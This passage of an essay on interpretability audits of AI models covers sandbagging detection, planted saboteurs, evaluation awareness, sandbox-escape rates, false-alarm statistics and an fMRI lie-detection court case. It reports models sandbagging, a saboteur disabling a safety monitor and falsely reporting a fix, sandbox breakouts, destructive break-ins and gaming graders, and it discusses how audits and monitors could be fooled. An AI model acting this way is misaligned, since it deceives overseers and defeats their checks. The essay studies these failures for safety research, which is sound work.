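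Probes were among the more promising methods. They correctly indicated deception in a faulty model across many tests, whereas transcripts mostly misled the auditors. But probes also gave false alarms, and the auditors had trouble telling these from correct readings, which made the correct ones less useful.

Removing the fault was easier than detecting it. A small amount of training on correct answers restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training as a precaution in the short term. They do not estimate how often any method would work, given that the study had ten models across a trial and the main game, and a single team of auditors.

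Anthropic's audit did better on an easier problem. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two harmless. An AI agent put all five through a light version of Anthropic's normal pre-release audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each harmless model.

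The evidence was in the models' behavior. In one transcript, the sabotage was visible without reading the model's activations. The saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the problem was fixed.

Without Bowman, the agent would have caught only one saboteur. It almost always flagged sabotage when it summarised individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them into one report. The five test models also misbehaved in many minor ways, which hid the serious cases in the averages. An audit that reads activations would have the same problem on a larger scale, since each transcript contains thousands of activations.

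The saboteurs did not try to hide, so this is a minimum standard for an audit. Treutlein and colleagues suggest repeating the test with models that sabotage work more subtly, conceal their intentions or behave well when they notice an audit. White-box tools would be more likely to prove useful in such a test.

### How far planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that brief extra training on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model. A fault that develops gradually throughout training could be spread more widely through the model. Some planted faults, like Haiku's motive, are also unusually easy to put into words.

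But some planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. In AISI's exercise, an opposing team trained the models specifically to defeat the auditors, which is closer to what a malicious developer would do than to an accident. Because the models were trained directly to underperform, they didn't need to reason about when to do it, so a monitor couldn't catch them by reading their chains of thought. A model that worked out such a strategy for itself might leave more evidence, but it might also adapt to the audit, which the planted versions couldn't do.

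*AuditBench* gives some idea of how much these details matter. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest, even though both types had the same 14 behaviours. Since planting the same fault differently can cut the success rate by more than half, nobody should expect any of these rates to carry over to natural faults.

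Natural faults are what developers want to find, but researchers know only about the ones they have found, so they can't calculate what share they missed. As a compromise, researchers could put a realistic mistake into an otherwise normal training process and see whether auditors find the resulting fault without a hint. The untranslated answers that led Claude Opus 4.6 to switch languages would be a good candidate, since that mistake actually happened and produced an unintended fault.

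### Internal checks in real releases

Anthropic has used white-box tools in its audits of several models before release. The tools' clearest contribution to an early audit was the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, without which Anthropic would have had a perfect score and little idea how far to trust that score.

With Opus 4.6, interpretability mainly explained faults that were already visible. The NLA's readings led researchers to the faulty training data behind the language switching, and helped them interpret the case where the model ignored a tool's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the NLA to study a fault they call *answer thrashing*, in which Opus repeatedly wrote a wrong answer, such as 48, while its working kept giving 24. The model seemed increasingly frustrated at being unable to write the right answer. The researchers suspected it had memorised maths problems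 with incorrect answers, and the NLA helped them trace the behaviour to its training data.

After finding a cause like this, a developer can correct the faulty data instead of training the model to hide the symptom. But in each case somebody had already noticed the behaviour, whereas a scan in Amodei's sense would have to reveal a fault that nobody had seen.

Anthropic came closer to this with Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside guide to the model's system card, lists features that Anthropic's sparse autoencoder learned, including ones for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt and shame over wrongdoing. Anthropic's researchers used calculations like those in circuit tracing to estimate which features affected the model's behaviour. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment assessment, they regularly found patterns for rule-breaking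 and concealment while the model was doing something it shouldn't, even when its written reasoning contained no sign of them. They also found unwritten reasoning about how a grader would score the model's work, as with the forbidden macro.

These readings added information that the chain of thought left out, but they weren't a diagnosis of the whole model. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals in Mythos Preview but still thought the remaining risks were not negligible. A feature for concealment can also be active when a model recognises that an action would look like concealment, so its activity doesn't prove that the model intends to deceive.

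Claude models carry out much of the auditing, so they could be too lenient with one another. Anthropic tested for one form of leniency by telling models that Claude had written a transcript and checking whether they rated it more highly. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, according to *Section 4b*, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable preference. The newer models' results are reassuring about simple favouritism, but the test didn't check whether two Claude models would overlook the same fault.

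#### Mythos 5.2 and the measurement of test awareness

Anthropic used internal readings to score Mythos 5.2 for evaluation awareness. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. According to cheema, 43 percent of transcripts reached this level, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

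This measures something different from the 29 percent that the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes for Mythos Preview. That figure is the share of transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected anything, so the two can't be plotted together to show how fast awareness is growing.

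The new score should be more useful, because awareness matters mainly if it changes what a model does. But it doesn't measure the effect, which is what cheema asked for, and a judge can see a connection in the readings that isn't there. To show that awareness caused a choice, researchers would have to suppress the awareness and rerun the same scenario, as they did with Sonnet 4.5.

One of the best results in the Mythos 5.2 assessment came from testing whether the model would escape a *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep an AI agent away from other systems. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios, with most tasks solvable only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1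 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. As in AISI's hacking test, greater awareness of being tested could explain some of the improvement.

Comparing two earlier models suggests that awareness isn't the whole explanation. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had nearly the same awareness scores, 35 and 36 percent, but Mythos 5.1 went outside the sandbox in 21 percent of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent. Something other than awareness must account for most of that difference, unless the models' awareness differs much more in the sandbox than in the ordinary audit. Anthropic could check this by applying its white-box score to the sandbox runs.

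OpenAI publicly emphasises model internals less, and its alignment tests mainly measure what a model writes and does. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has concentrated on probes that need little compute and on investigating particular behaviours. Most of the public evidence about internal checks on finished models therefore comes from one company assessing its own products.

### After the break-ins

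Anthropic's interpretability analyses of Mythos 5 are relevant to the break-ins of 2026. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the analyses indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive while it took them. The company nevertheless judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than Mythos Preview's.

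This finding fits AISI's explanation of the break-ins, "motivated reasoning", better than it fits an honest mistake, because a model that represents an action as forbidden and does it anyway has not simply misunderstood the rules. But the system card's analysis covered the model's behaviour in other tests. It also can't establish whether Mythos 5 believed the people it attacked were real, since a model could regard an attack as against the rules of an exercise and still believe the target was simulated.

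The most informative published experiment on Mythos 5's motives was behavioural. AISI's researchers did reruns in which they added evidence that the victim was a real person. A natural next step would be to read the model's activations during the same reruns. If internal signs that the model believed the victim was real grew stronger with the added evidence, while the attacks continued at the same rate, it would be much harder to defend the claim that Mythos 5 didn't know the victim was real. If the signs hardly changed, confusion would become a more plausible explanation. Either result would need checking against cases where the model clearly did or didn't believe that a person was real.

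### Whether a release has ever depended on a scan

There seems to be no public case of an internal reading alone delaying or stopping a release. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because of its hacking ability, which ordinary capability tests could establish. thezvi explains in *Claude Mythos* that the model could have given attackers previously unknown ways into essentially all major software. White-box analysis of Mythos 5 found something worrying about the model's behaviour, but Anthropic still released it.

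Internal analysis has had more influence on the work before a release. It led Anthropic to faulty training data for Opus 4.6, and it has changed how much weight the company puts on good behaviour in its tests. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2's suspicion that it is being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, so Anthropic draws on evidence from interpretability, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing.

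Anthropic has also moved some checks earlier. Before letting its own staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, it set aside 24 hours for alignment testing, with interpretability researchers on the team that reviewed the results. This is the closest thing so far to a check that involves looking inside a model and that the model must pass before use. It was not very effective, since it missed the model's most concerning behaviours, which only became apparent later. A day is a short time to use tools whose output often takes a specialist to interpret.

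The company's formal argument for safety gives internal checks a supporting role. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, offers four grounds for thinking that its models are unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed:

- Earlier Anthropic models haven't had one.
- Researchers who deliberately designed training processes to produce misalignment gained experience of how it arises.
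- The particular processes used to train the current models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment, which includes the white-box work, makes it unlikely.

The report also argues that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm even if some misalignment existed. A poor result on an internal check would weaken one part of this argument, but the argument doesn't require a model to pass any particular scan. The report lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than Anthropic believes.

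Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk from misalignment because of the break-ins, not because of any internal check, and it still released Fable 5.1.

#### Disclosure before mandates

In September 2025, California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires disclosure rather than scans, roughly as Amodei had recommended. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework in response, and its system card for Mythos Preview covers tests under both that framework and the company's own scaling policy.

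A company can comply with the California law without reading a model's activations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further by asking developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and justify their safety, but it doesn't require an interpretability scan before release either. Given auditors' results on planted faults, that is probably the right choice for now. A compulsory scan with today's tools would miss many faults, and in a test like AISI's it would have delayed every sound model.

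Companies now disclose more than they did when Amodei wrote, including scores for evaluation awareness, but they still decide what to measure and how to describe it. For Mythos 5.2, cheema finds even the basic share of test-aware transcripts unclear, because the wording is confusing and the results are incomplete. A modest, useful requirement at this stage might be for developers who cite white-box evidence to publish how the same tools did on models with known faults, and how often they flagged models without any.

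The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, cites Mythos Preview in arguing that tests before release can no longer be the main means of control, because models behave differently when they suspect a test. It wants developers to release models in stages, monitor them in use, prepare for incidents and renew their authorisation at intervals. A scan of the model's internals could be part of each renewal, when investigators would have records of real use to guide them that they wouldn't have before release.

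## What a clean result would prove

If a developer scans a model before release and finds nothing wrong, the model may be sound, or the scan may have missed a fault. Doctors face the same uncertainty when a test comes back negative, and the arithmetic they use to interpret the result works equally well for AI models.

A test's *sensitivity* is the share of faulty models it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound models it clears. The meaning of a result also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the fault is.

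Imagine 1,000 models, 200 of which have a dangerous tendency, and a scan with 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. The scan flags 190 of the dangerous models and misses 10. It clears 760 of the 800 sound models and wrongly flags 40. Of the 770 models it clears, 10 are dangerous, or 1.3 percent. If its sensitivity is only 50 percent, it misses 100 dangerous models, and 11.6 percent of the 860 it clears are dangerous. In general, with base rate *p*:

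P(dangerous, given a clean result) = *p*(1 − sensitivity) / [*p*(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity]

| Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Dangerous share of cleared models | Dangerous share of flagged models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 95% | 1.3% | 83% |
| 20% | 50% | 95% | 11.6% | 71% |
| 1% | 95% | 95% | 0.05% | 16% |
| 1% | 50% | 95% | 0.5% | 9% |

When dangerous models are rare, most flags are false alarms, even with the better scan. If 1 percent of models are dangerous, a flag raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 1 percent to about 16 percent. That is still a good reason to investigate the model before releasing it.

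Nobody knows the base rate. Developers haven't released hundreds of comparable models and found out which were dangerous, so any figure is a judgment. Two people who start with different figures can still agree on how much a clean result should change them. With the better scan, a clean result divides the odds of danger by 19, so somebody who thought a model had a 50 percent chance of being dangerous should lower that to 5 percent. With 50 percent sensitivity, it divides the odds by only 1.9, and the same person should lower their estimate to about 34 percent.

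Published results are far below 95 percent sensitivity. Even with an NLA, the AI auditor found Claude Haiku 3.5's planted motive in at most 15 percent of attempts. With 15 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, a clean result would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to about 18 percent. This comparison is somewhat harsh, since identifying a motive is harder than noticing that something is wrong.

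A developer would also need many faulty models to show that a scan has high sensitivity. If the scan's sensitivity were 95 percent, it would have just under a 5 percent chance of catching 59 faulty models in a row, so a developer who saw that result could be fairly confident that the sensitivity was at least 95 percent. The scan would have to catch about 3,000 faulty models without a miss to show the 99.9 percent reliability that Nanda has in mind.

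Those models would also have to differ from one another and resemble faults that might really occur. *AuditBench* has 56 faulty models, but they cover only 14 behaviours and are all built on one underlying model. A single overall score can also hide large differences in how well a scan detects each fault, since deception probes catch some kinds of lie much better than others. A scan that worked well on false statements about facts could still be poor at detecting power-seeking.

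### Many readings and a dead salmon

A scan of a whole model would combine many readings, and each one could be a false alarm. In the NLA study of evaluation awareness, one reading out of 50 was enough to flag a transcript. If each reading has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, this rule flags about 39 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of the transcripts that should not be flagged.

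Readings from the same transcript probably aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower. The standard way to reduce false alarms is to set a stricter threshold for flagging each reading. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.02 percent per reading would keep the rate for a whole transcript to about 1 percent. A stricter threshold flags fewer sound models, but it also misses more real signs of trouble, which makes a clean result less informative.

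Brain researchers have a famous example of what happens without such a correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts how, in 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the photographs.

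The analysis divided the brain into small cubes called voxels and tested each one separately. If each of 100,000 voxels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking active by luck, about 100 will look active in any brain, dead or alive. The researchers wanted to show why such analyses need correcting. However, *Go Figure* (2025) says many readers misunderstood the message, because the study's only figure showed the results before correction.

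Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake on a larger scale. About 12 million of the features in Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet fired at least once in a large sample of text. If researchers compared honest and deceptive answers on each one, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match each time, chance alone would make about 12,000 features seem related to deception.

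#### Testing the method on a scrambled model

Correcting for the number of readings doesn't solve every problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even methods that alter a model's parts produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, where there was nothing to explain.

The paper recommends running the same method on scrambled copies of the model. If *B* is the number of scrambled copies and *k* is the number on which the method scores at least as well as on the real model, then

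*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *B*)

Here *p* is the usual statistical measure of how easily chance could produce the result. With 100 copies, the lowest possible *p* is 1/101, or about 1 percent.

Its own experiments had mixed results. At every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, linear probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing. But they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

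Another experiment tested whether the locations of places could be predicted from the activations for their names in Pythia-160M, a small open model. Much of the location information was already present in the numbers the model assigns to words before any processing. Later layers added a little more, and by the end the trained model was clearly ahead of the scrambled ones. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results don't show how many findings about frontier models would pass.

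A deception probe that worked equally well on a scrambled model would fail this test, because it would be detecting differences in the text rather than anything the real model had computed. *AgentDecept* showed that such a probe is possible by finding signs of falsification by Gemini in another model's activations. The probe could still be useful, but it would give developers little that they couldn't get by reading the transcript.

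### Lie detection by brain scan

Scientists have already tried to detect lies by scanning the human brain. *Functional MRI*, or fMRI, measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. In 2002, Daniel Langleben of the University of Pennsylvania found five brain areas that were intensely active when people hid information but not when they told the truth. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* describes later speculation that scanners might catch terrorists at airports and perjurers in court.

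In a typical fMRI lie-detection experiment, volunteers pretended to steal a ring or a watch, then lay in the scanner and denied taking either. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* gives accuracy rates of 71 to 90 percent for these mock thefts. By 2010, two American companies were offering fMRI lie detection as a service.

#### United States v. Semrau

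One of them, Cephos, supplied the evidence in the best-known court case. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, was on trial in Tennessee for healthcare fraud. His lawyer wanted to use brain scans to show that he had billed in good faith.

Steven Laken, the founder of Cephos, scanned Semrau twice in December 2009. Semrau passed when the questions were about billing codes and failed when they were about charges for a particular medical test. Laken thought fatigue might have affected the failed scan. He shortened the questions and scanned Semrau again two weeks later, and Semrau passed.

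Laken also discounted the failure because, in one study, the method had recognised only 6 percent of truthful people as truthful. He inferred in his report that when someone who claimed to be truthful failed the scan, the result was accurate only 6 percent of the time. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010) quotes the statistician Peter Imrey, who called this inference simply incorrect.

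Laken had confused specificity with the chance that a flagged person is lying. A specificity of 6 percent means the scan flags 94 percent of truthful people. If half the people tested are lying and the scan flags all of them, about 52 percent of the people it flags are lying. Failing such a scan is therefore almost no evidence of whether someone is lying.

The trial court excluded the scans, and a jury convicted Semrau on three counts. In September 2012, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion, in what it described as the first such ruling in a US criminal case. Judge Stranch (2012), in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, wrote that nobody had established the method's error rates for real-world lies. The studies had tested people aged 18 to 50 who had little to lose, while Semrau was 63 and facing prison. Laken also admitted that he could not tell whether a particular answer was true, only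 whether Semrau had been truthful overall.

The third scan also troubled the court. If Laken could dismiss a failure because the method so often failed truthful people, he could keep testing anyone until they passed. *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012), a legal scholar's piece for Stanford Law School, supports the decision given what scientists knew at the time.

#### Why the laboratory results did not carry over

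The volunteers lied because the researchers had told them to, so it is debatable whether they were lying at all. They also had to remember which object they had taken, pay attention when it came up and hold back the natural answer. Each could cause the brain activity that researchers attributed to deception. In a 2008 experiment by Jonathan Hakun and colleagues, the activity appeared when people saw the item they had chosen, whether or not they were lying about it.

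*Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (Lee, Niu and colleagues, 2024) measured how serious this problem can be. Volunteers could earn more by misleading another player about which of two options paid that player better. A predictor trained on their brain scans distinguished deceptive from honest behaviour 78.8 percent of the time. The researchers then applied it to a game with the same payoffs, in which volunteers only said which option they preferred, so nobody could lie. The predictor still identified selfish choices 69.7 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from its accuracy on deception. It had apparently learned to detect selfishness, or something else the two games had in common.

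Lee and colleagues partly repaired the predictor by retraining it to detect deception while doing no better than chance on the game without lies. Some brain regions still carried useful information. Researchers similarly improved deception probes for AI models by adding training examples that separated lying from following instructions. In both cases, the researchers could correct only for a confusion they had already thought of.

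Spontaneous lies are harder to study because researchers often can't tell which statements are false. In 2009, Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton studied them by paying people to predict coin flips and letting them report their own success. Some people reported far too many wins to be honest, though this did not reveal which individual reports were lies. These people had more activity in the front of the brain when they had decided to lie, and even more when they passed up a chance to lie. A lie detector based on that activity might have responded most strongly to the honest answers.

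People can also interfere with the test. In a study that the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience describes, accuracy fell from 100 percent to 33 percent when volunteers made tiny movements of a finger or toe. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*, published in 2021, roughly two decades after the first results, lists low stakes and instructed lies among the field's persistent problems.

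### Where the comparison favours AI, and where it fails

AI researchers have much better access to what they study than brain researchers do. An fMRI scanner infers brain activity from blood flow, but a developer can record every activation in a model exactly. Laken could never scan Semrau twice in the same state, because Semrau got tired and remembered the questions. A developer can restore a model to the moment before it produced a statement and run it a thousand times with one detail changed. AISI reran Mythos 5's attack this way to test the model's excuses.

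Researchers can also alter a model's parts and observe the effect, which helps to separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it, but they have to choose the right alteration. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a system that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. If a researcher switches off just one part, the output doesn't change, so the other part seems to produce the output alone. The researcher can discover that both parts matter only by forcing each one to 1 while the input is 0.

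Real networks often have backup routes to the same behavior. If researchers suppress a pattern linked to deception and the model behaves as before, they can't conclude that the pattern played no part, because another route may have taken over. They can keep trying other alterations, though, which would be impossible with a human defendant.

The comparison with medicine fails at a more basic level because AI researchers have no catalogue of confirmed faults to check a scan against. Radiologists can recognise a tumour on a scan because surgeons and pathologists have confirmed many tumours by examining the tissue. Doctors can therefore compare a new scan with known cases and work out how often scans are wrong. AI researchers have no equivalent of a tissue sample that would settle whether a model intends to deceive.

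Laken ran into this problem too, and said in court that the difficulty with lie detection is knowing "the real world baseline truth". Only Semrau knew whether he had meant to commit fraud. The jury's verdict could not have settled whether the scans were right either. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* points out that the outcome of a trial is not an objective measure of who lied.

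AI developers can at least create faulty models on purpose, which gives them a kind of reference case that lie detection researchers never had. But planted faults may not resemble natural ones, and a new model may differ from the models used to test the scan, much as Semrau differed from the volunteers.

Developers could start a catalogue with natural faults that they have confirmed by other means. Claude Opus 4.6's language switching would be a good entry because its cause is known. Mythos 5's break-ins would be more important but less certain, because the motive is disputed even though the behaviour is well documented. If developers kept the weights of such models, they could try every new scanning method on them. The catalogue would grow slowly and would lack any fault that a model had hidden from everyone.

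### The scan as a held-out test

Even a scan with very low error rates could lose its value if developers used it carelessly. Amodei explains why by comparing interpretability to the *test set* in machine learning. Researchers usually train a system on some of their data and hold back the rest to test it. A system that has trained on its test data can score well without understanding the subject, like a student who has seen the exam questions.

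On this view, the scan is like the test set, and the methods developers use to shape a model's behaviour, such as rewarding answers that people prefer, are like the training set.

Developers could quickly destroy the scan's independence by training directly on its output. If they rewarded the model whenever a deception probe gave a low score, training would adjust the weights in whatever way lowered the score. A low score afterwards would show that the training had worked, but not whether the model had become more honest.

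A scan could also lose its independence slowly if developers consult it repeatedly and change the training in response. A "pass" or "fail" result gives them at most one bit of information, so ten results give at most ten bits. Training directly on the scan passes on far more, which is why Amodei considers it the greater danger. But even a few bits can matter if developers use them to choose which model to release.

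Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all of them dangerous, and releases the first that passes a scan that detects 95 percent of dangerous models. Each version has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the scan's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Similar versions would probably tend to pass or fail together, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 5 percent.

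The MRI comparison fits less well when a developer repeatedly scans and retrains a model, because each round makes the scan a less independent test. A doctor can scan a patient after every round of treatment without this problem, because a tumour doesn't change in response to the doctor's reading of the scan. Amodei doesn't say how many scans would be too many.

How a developer responds to a scan also matters. A developer who corrects the training data behind Opus 4.6's language switching can check whether the switching stops without relying on the NLA. If the developer instead retrained the model until Russian no longer appeared in the NLA's output, that output would be the only evidence that the problem was fixed.

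Developers should also disclose how many times they scanned a model and what they changed between scans. The court could properly judge Semrau's final scan only because it knew about the earlier ones.

#### The case for using internal signals in training

In February 2026, Goodfire argued that developers should use interpretability to guide training, an approach it calls *intentional design*. Engineers call a heater on a timer an open-loop system because it runs for an hour however warm the room gets, while a thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the temperature and adjusts. Goodfire says training is usually closer to the timer, and that interpretability could make it more like the thermostat.

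Amodei compared AI progress to a bus that people can't stop but can steer. Goodfire thinks the situation is worse, because the driver is looking in a fogged-up mirror and turns a badly connected steering wheel only once every few hours. If developers refuse to look inside a model while training it, they may find a fault only at the end, and then have to guess how to fix it.

In its first demonstration, described in *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire used probes on a model's activations as rewards during training to reduce *hallucinations*, the false claims that models make up. The model hallucinated less, with no unwanted side effects, and the probes still worked as monitors afterwards. This is good evidence that training on an internal signal doesn't always make that signal unreliable. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that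 training pressure can make internal signals unreliable, but that in some conditions it produces honest models instead.

Hallucinations are a relatively safe place to try this because researchers can check a model's claims against outside facts, and so could find out if the probe stopped working. For a hidden intention to deceive, the scan might be the only evidence, in which case nobody could independently tell if it had failed.

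Goodfire also plans to use methods that don't simply reward a good reading. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum post, describes one that splits each training update into meaningful parts so that developers can choose which to apply. The post's author isn't sure whether this avoids the usual problem. A commenter thought some ways of connecting interpretability to training could be good and others terrible, and that researchers need a theory to tell them apart.

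*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a 2026 post by Nanda, defends this research without recommending that companies adopt the methods now. He points out that "using internals in training" covers methods as different as removing an unwanted concept's activations during training, as in the project his team supervised, and rewarding a model for a low deception score. He also expects these methods to be very awkward to fit into frontier model training, so he sees them as a long-term bet with little immediate risk or benefit.

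One critic replied that they objected specifically to Goodfire being paid to help frontier companies train on internals, when the field needs interpretability as its held-out test. Nanda answered that he would be surprised if this were Goodfire's plan, and that his conversations with the company suggested it wasn't the main one.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, because research on small models doesn't spoil a test that developers need for a real release. Production models are harder. A sensible rule would be to train on internal signals only for faults that developers can also measure from outside the model, and to keep the checks for deception and power-seeking out of training. Developers could also use one set of tools during training and reserve another for the final check. This would protect the final check only partly, since tools that read the same activations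 may miss the same faults, and training that makes one unreliable could do the same to the other.

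## Whether five to ten years is plausible

Amodei made his bet on 24 April 2025. By early December 2026, a little over 19 months later, about a third of the five-year horizon and a sixth of the ten-year one had passed. How plausible the bet looks now depends on how much the scan has to do.

### Three milestones on the way to a scan

| Milestone | What the tools must do | Position in December 2026 |
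|---|---|---|
| Audit aid | Help investigators find or explain faults | Reached |
| Known-fault detection | Reliably flag most kinds of fault that researchers can already describe | Not reached |
| Unknown-fault detection | Have a high probability of revealing a serious fault that nobody has described | A few encouraging hints |

Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting "most model problems" by 2027 requires known-fault detection. "Most model problems" could also include unknown faults, but nobody could work out what share of those a tool had caught. If "by 2027" means before the year begins, Anthropic has less than four weeks left and will almost certainly miss the goal. If it means by the end of the year, Anthropic has about 13 months, which is still very little time given that an AI auditor with one of the best tools found a planted motive in at most 15 percent of attempts.

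The brain scan would probably also need to detect unknown faults. Most items on Amodei's list have familiar names, but a tendency to deceive can take a form that nobody has seen before. A scan that recognised only known forms could miss the models he worries about most.

### Reasons to expect fast progress

Amodei's forecast assumed the field would stay on its trajectory, and researchers have kept producing new methods. The Transformer Circuits Thread lists activation oracles in December 2025 and, in April 2026, a study of emotion concepts that influence what Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes. In May it added HeadVis, a tool for studying attention, which circuit tracing had taken as given. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the Jacobian lens and Cammarata's work on neurons also appeared between May and October.

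Some of these tools are themselves language models, so they may improve as models do. An NLA, for example, is built from copies of the model it reads. A more capable model should therefore produce a more capable NLA, though the NLA will also have more to translate.

The field of interpretability is small enough to grow quickly. Wiblin wrote in 2025 that it had gone from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. Only some of them will work on interpretability, but even 20 would noticeably enlarge a field this small.

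Funding could grow even faster. Astral Codex Ten says that tens of millions of dollars went into the field after a breakthrough in 2023. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing power. The two figures cover different periods, and much of the computing power will serve customers. Still, $100 million would be only 0.02 percent of $500 billion, so a developer that urgently needed better interpretability could afford to spend far more on it.

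### What it would cost to label every neuron

AI systems can also do much of the work. Goodfire's agents already write and test descriptions of neurons, and according to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, frontier agents could carry out Cammarata's approach on a massive scale.

A rough calculation suggests that developers could afford to describe every neuron in a very large model. In many current models, each neuron has three lists of weights. Two determine how strongly it fires, and one determines what it adds to the model's running total. If the running total has 7,000 entries, each neuron takes 21,000 weights, so a model with a trillion weights can have at most about 48 million neurons. Counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, as Cammarata does, gives about 95 million things to describe.

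If an agent processes 20,000 word-pieces to write and test each description, at $1 per million word-pieces, each description costs 2 cents and the whole set costs about $1.9 million. If the agent investigates more thoroughly and spends $1 on each, the total is $95 million. These prices are assumptions and leave out the cost of running the model on enough text to see when each neuron fires. But a company that signs deals for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power could pay either amount.

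Describing single neurons is cheap compared with checking how they combine. The same 48 million neurons form more than a quadrillion pairs, and checking every pair for a harmful combination would cost over $11 billion even at a thousandth of a cent each. Checking all larger groups would be infeasible. Researchers would need a good theory of which combinations matter, and the cost and time needed to develop one are much harder to estimate.

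### Trusting one AI to inspect another

People can't check 95 million descriptions, so they would have to rely on the models that wrote them. Honest mistakes are manageable, because checking 10,000 descriptions at random would give a good estimate of the error rate. Sabotage is much harder to find. If a dishonest model falsified only the 100 descriptions that would reveal its own fault, the same check would have about a 1 percent chance of including any of them.

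An honest inspector can also fail, as OpenAI's monitor did when it missed more violations after reading the other model's reasoning.

Developers could reduce both risks by having models from different companies describe the same neurons independently, and sending the disagreements to people. They could include an older model that is less capable but has a longer record. They could also test each description by using it to predict when its neuron will fire. This test doesn't depend on the honesty of the model that wrote the description, as long as that model doesn't choose the test texts or do the scoring. The test could still miss a neuron that behaves differently only on rare inputs.

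The problem is less serious for an audit aid, because an investigator can often confirm an AI's lead some other way, as Anthropic's researchers did when they found the faulty training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's language switching. It is more serious for detecting unknown faults, because the inspector's most important report would often be that it had found nothing, which would leave the investigator no lead to check.

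### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Frontier models change faster than researchers can test tools on them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four frontier models in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. If researchers need six months to make a varied set of faulty versions of one model, scan them all and count the faults the scan misses, the developer will have newer models by the time they finish, and the scan may work less well on those.

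Lindsey treats the growth of unwritten reasoning as a reason to develop internal monitors faster. But that growth also makes the monitors harder to check, because researchers often use a model's written reasoning to judge whether an internal reading is right.

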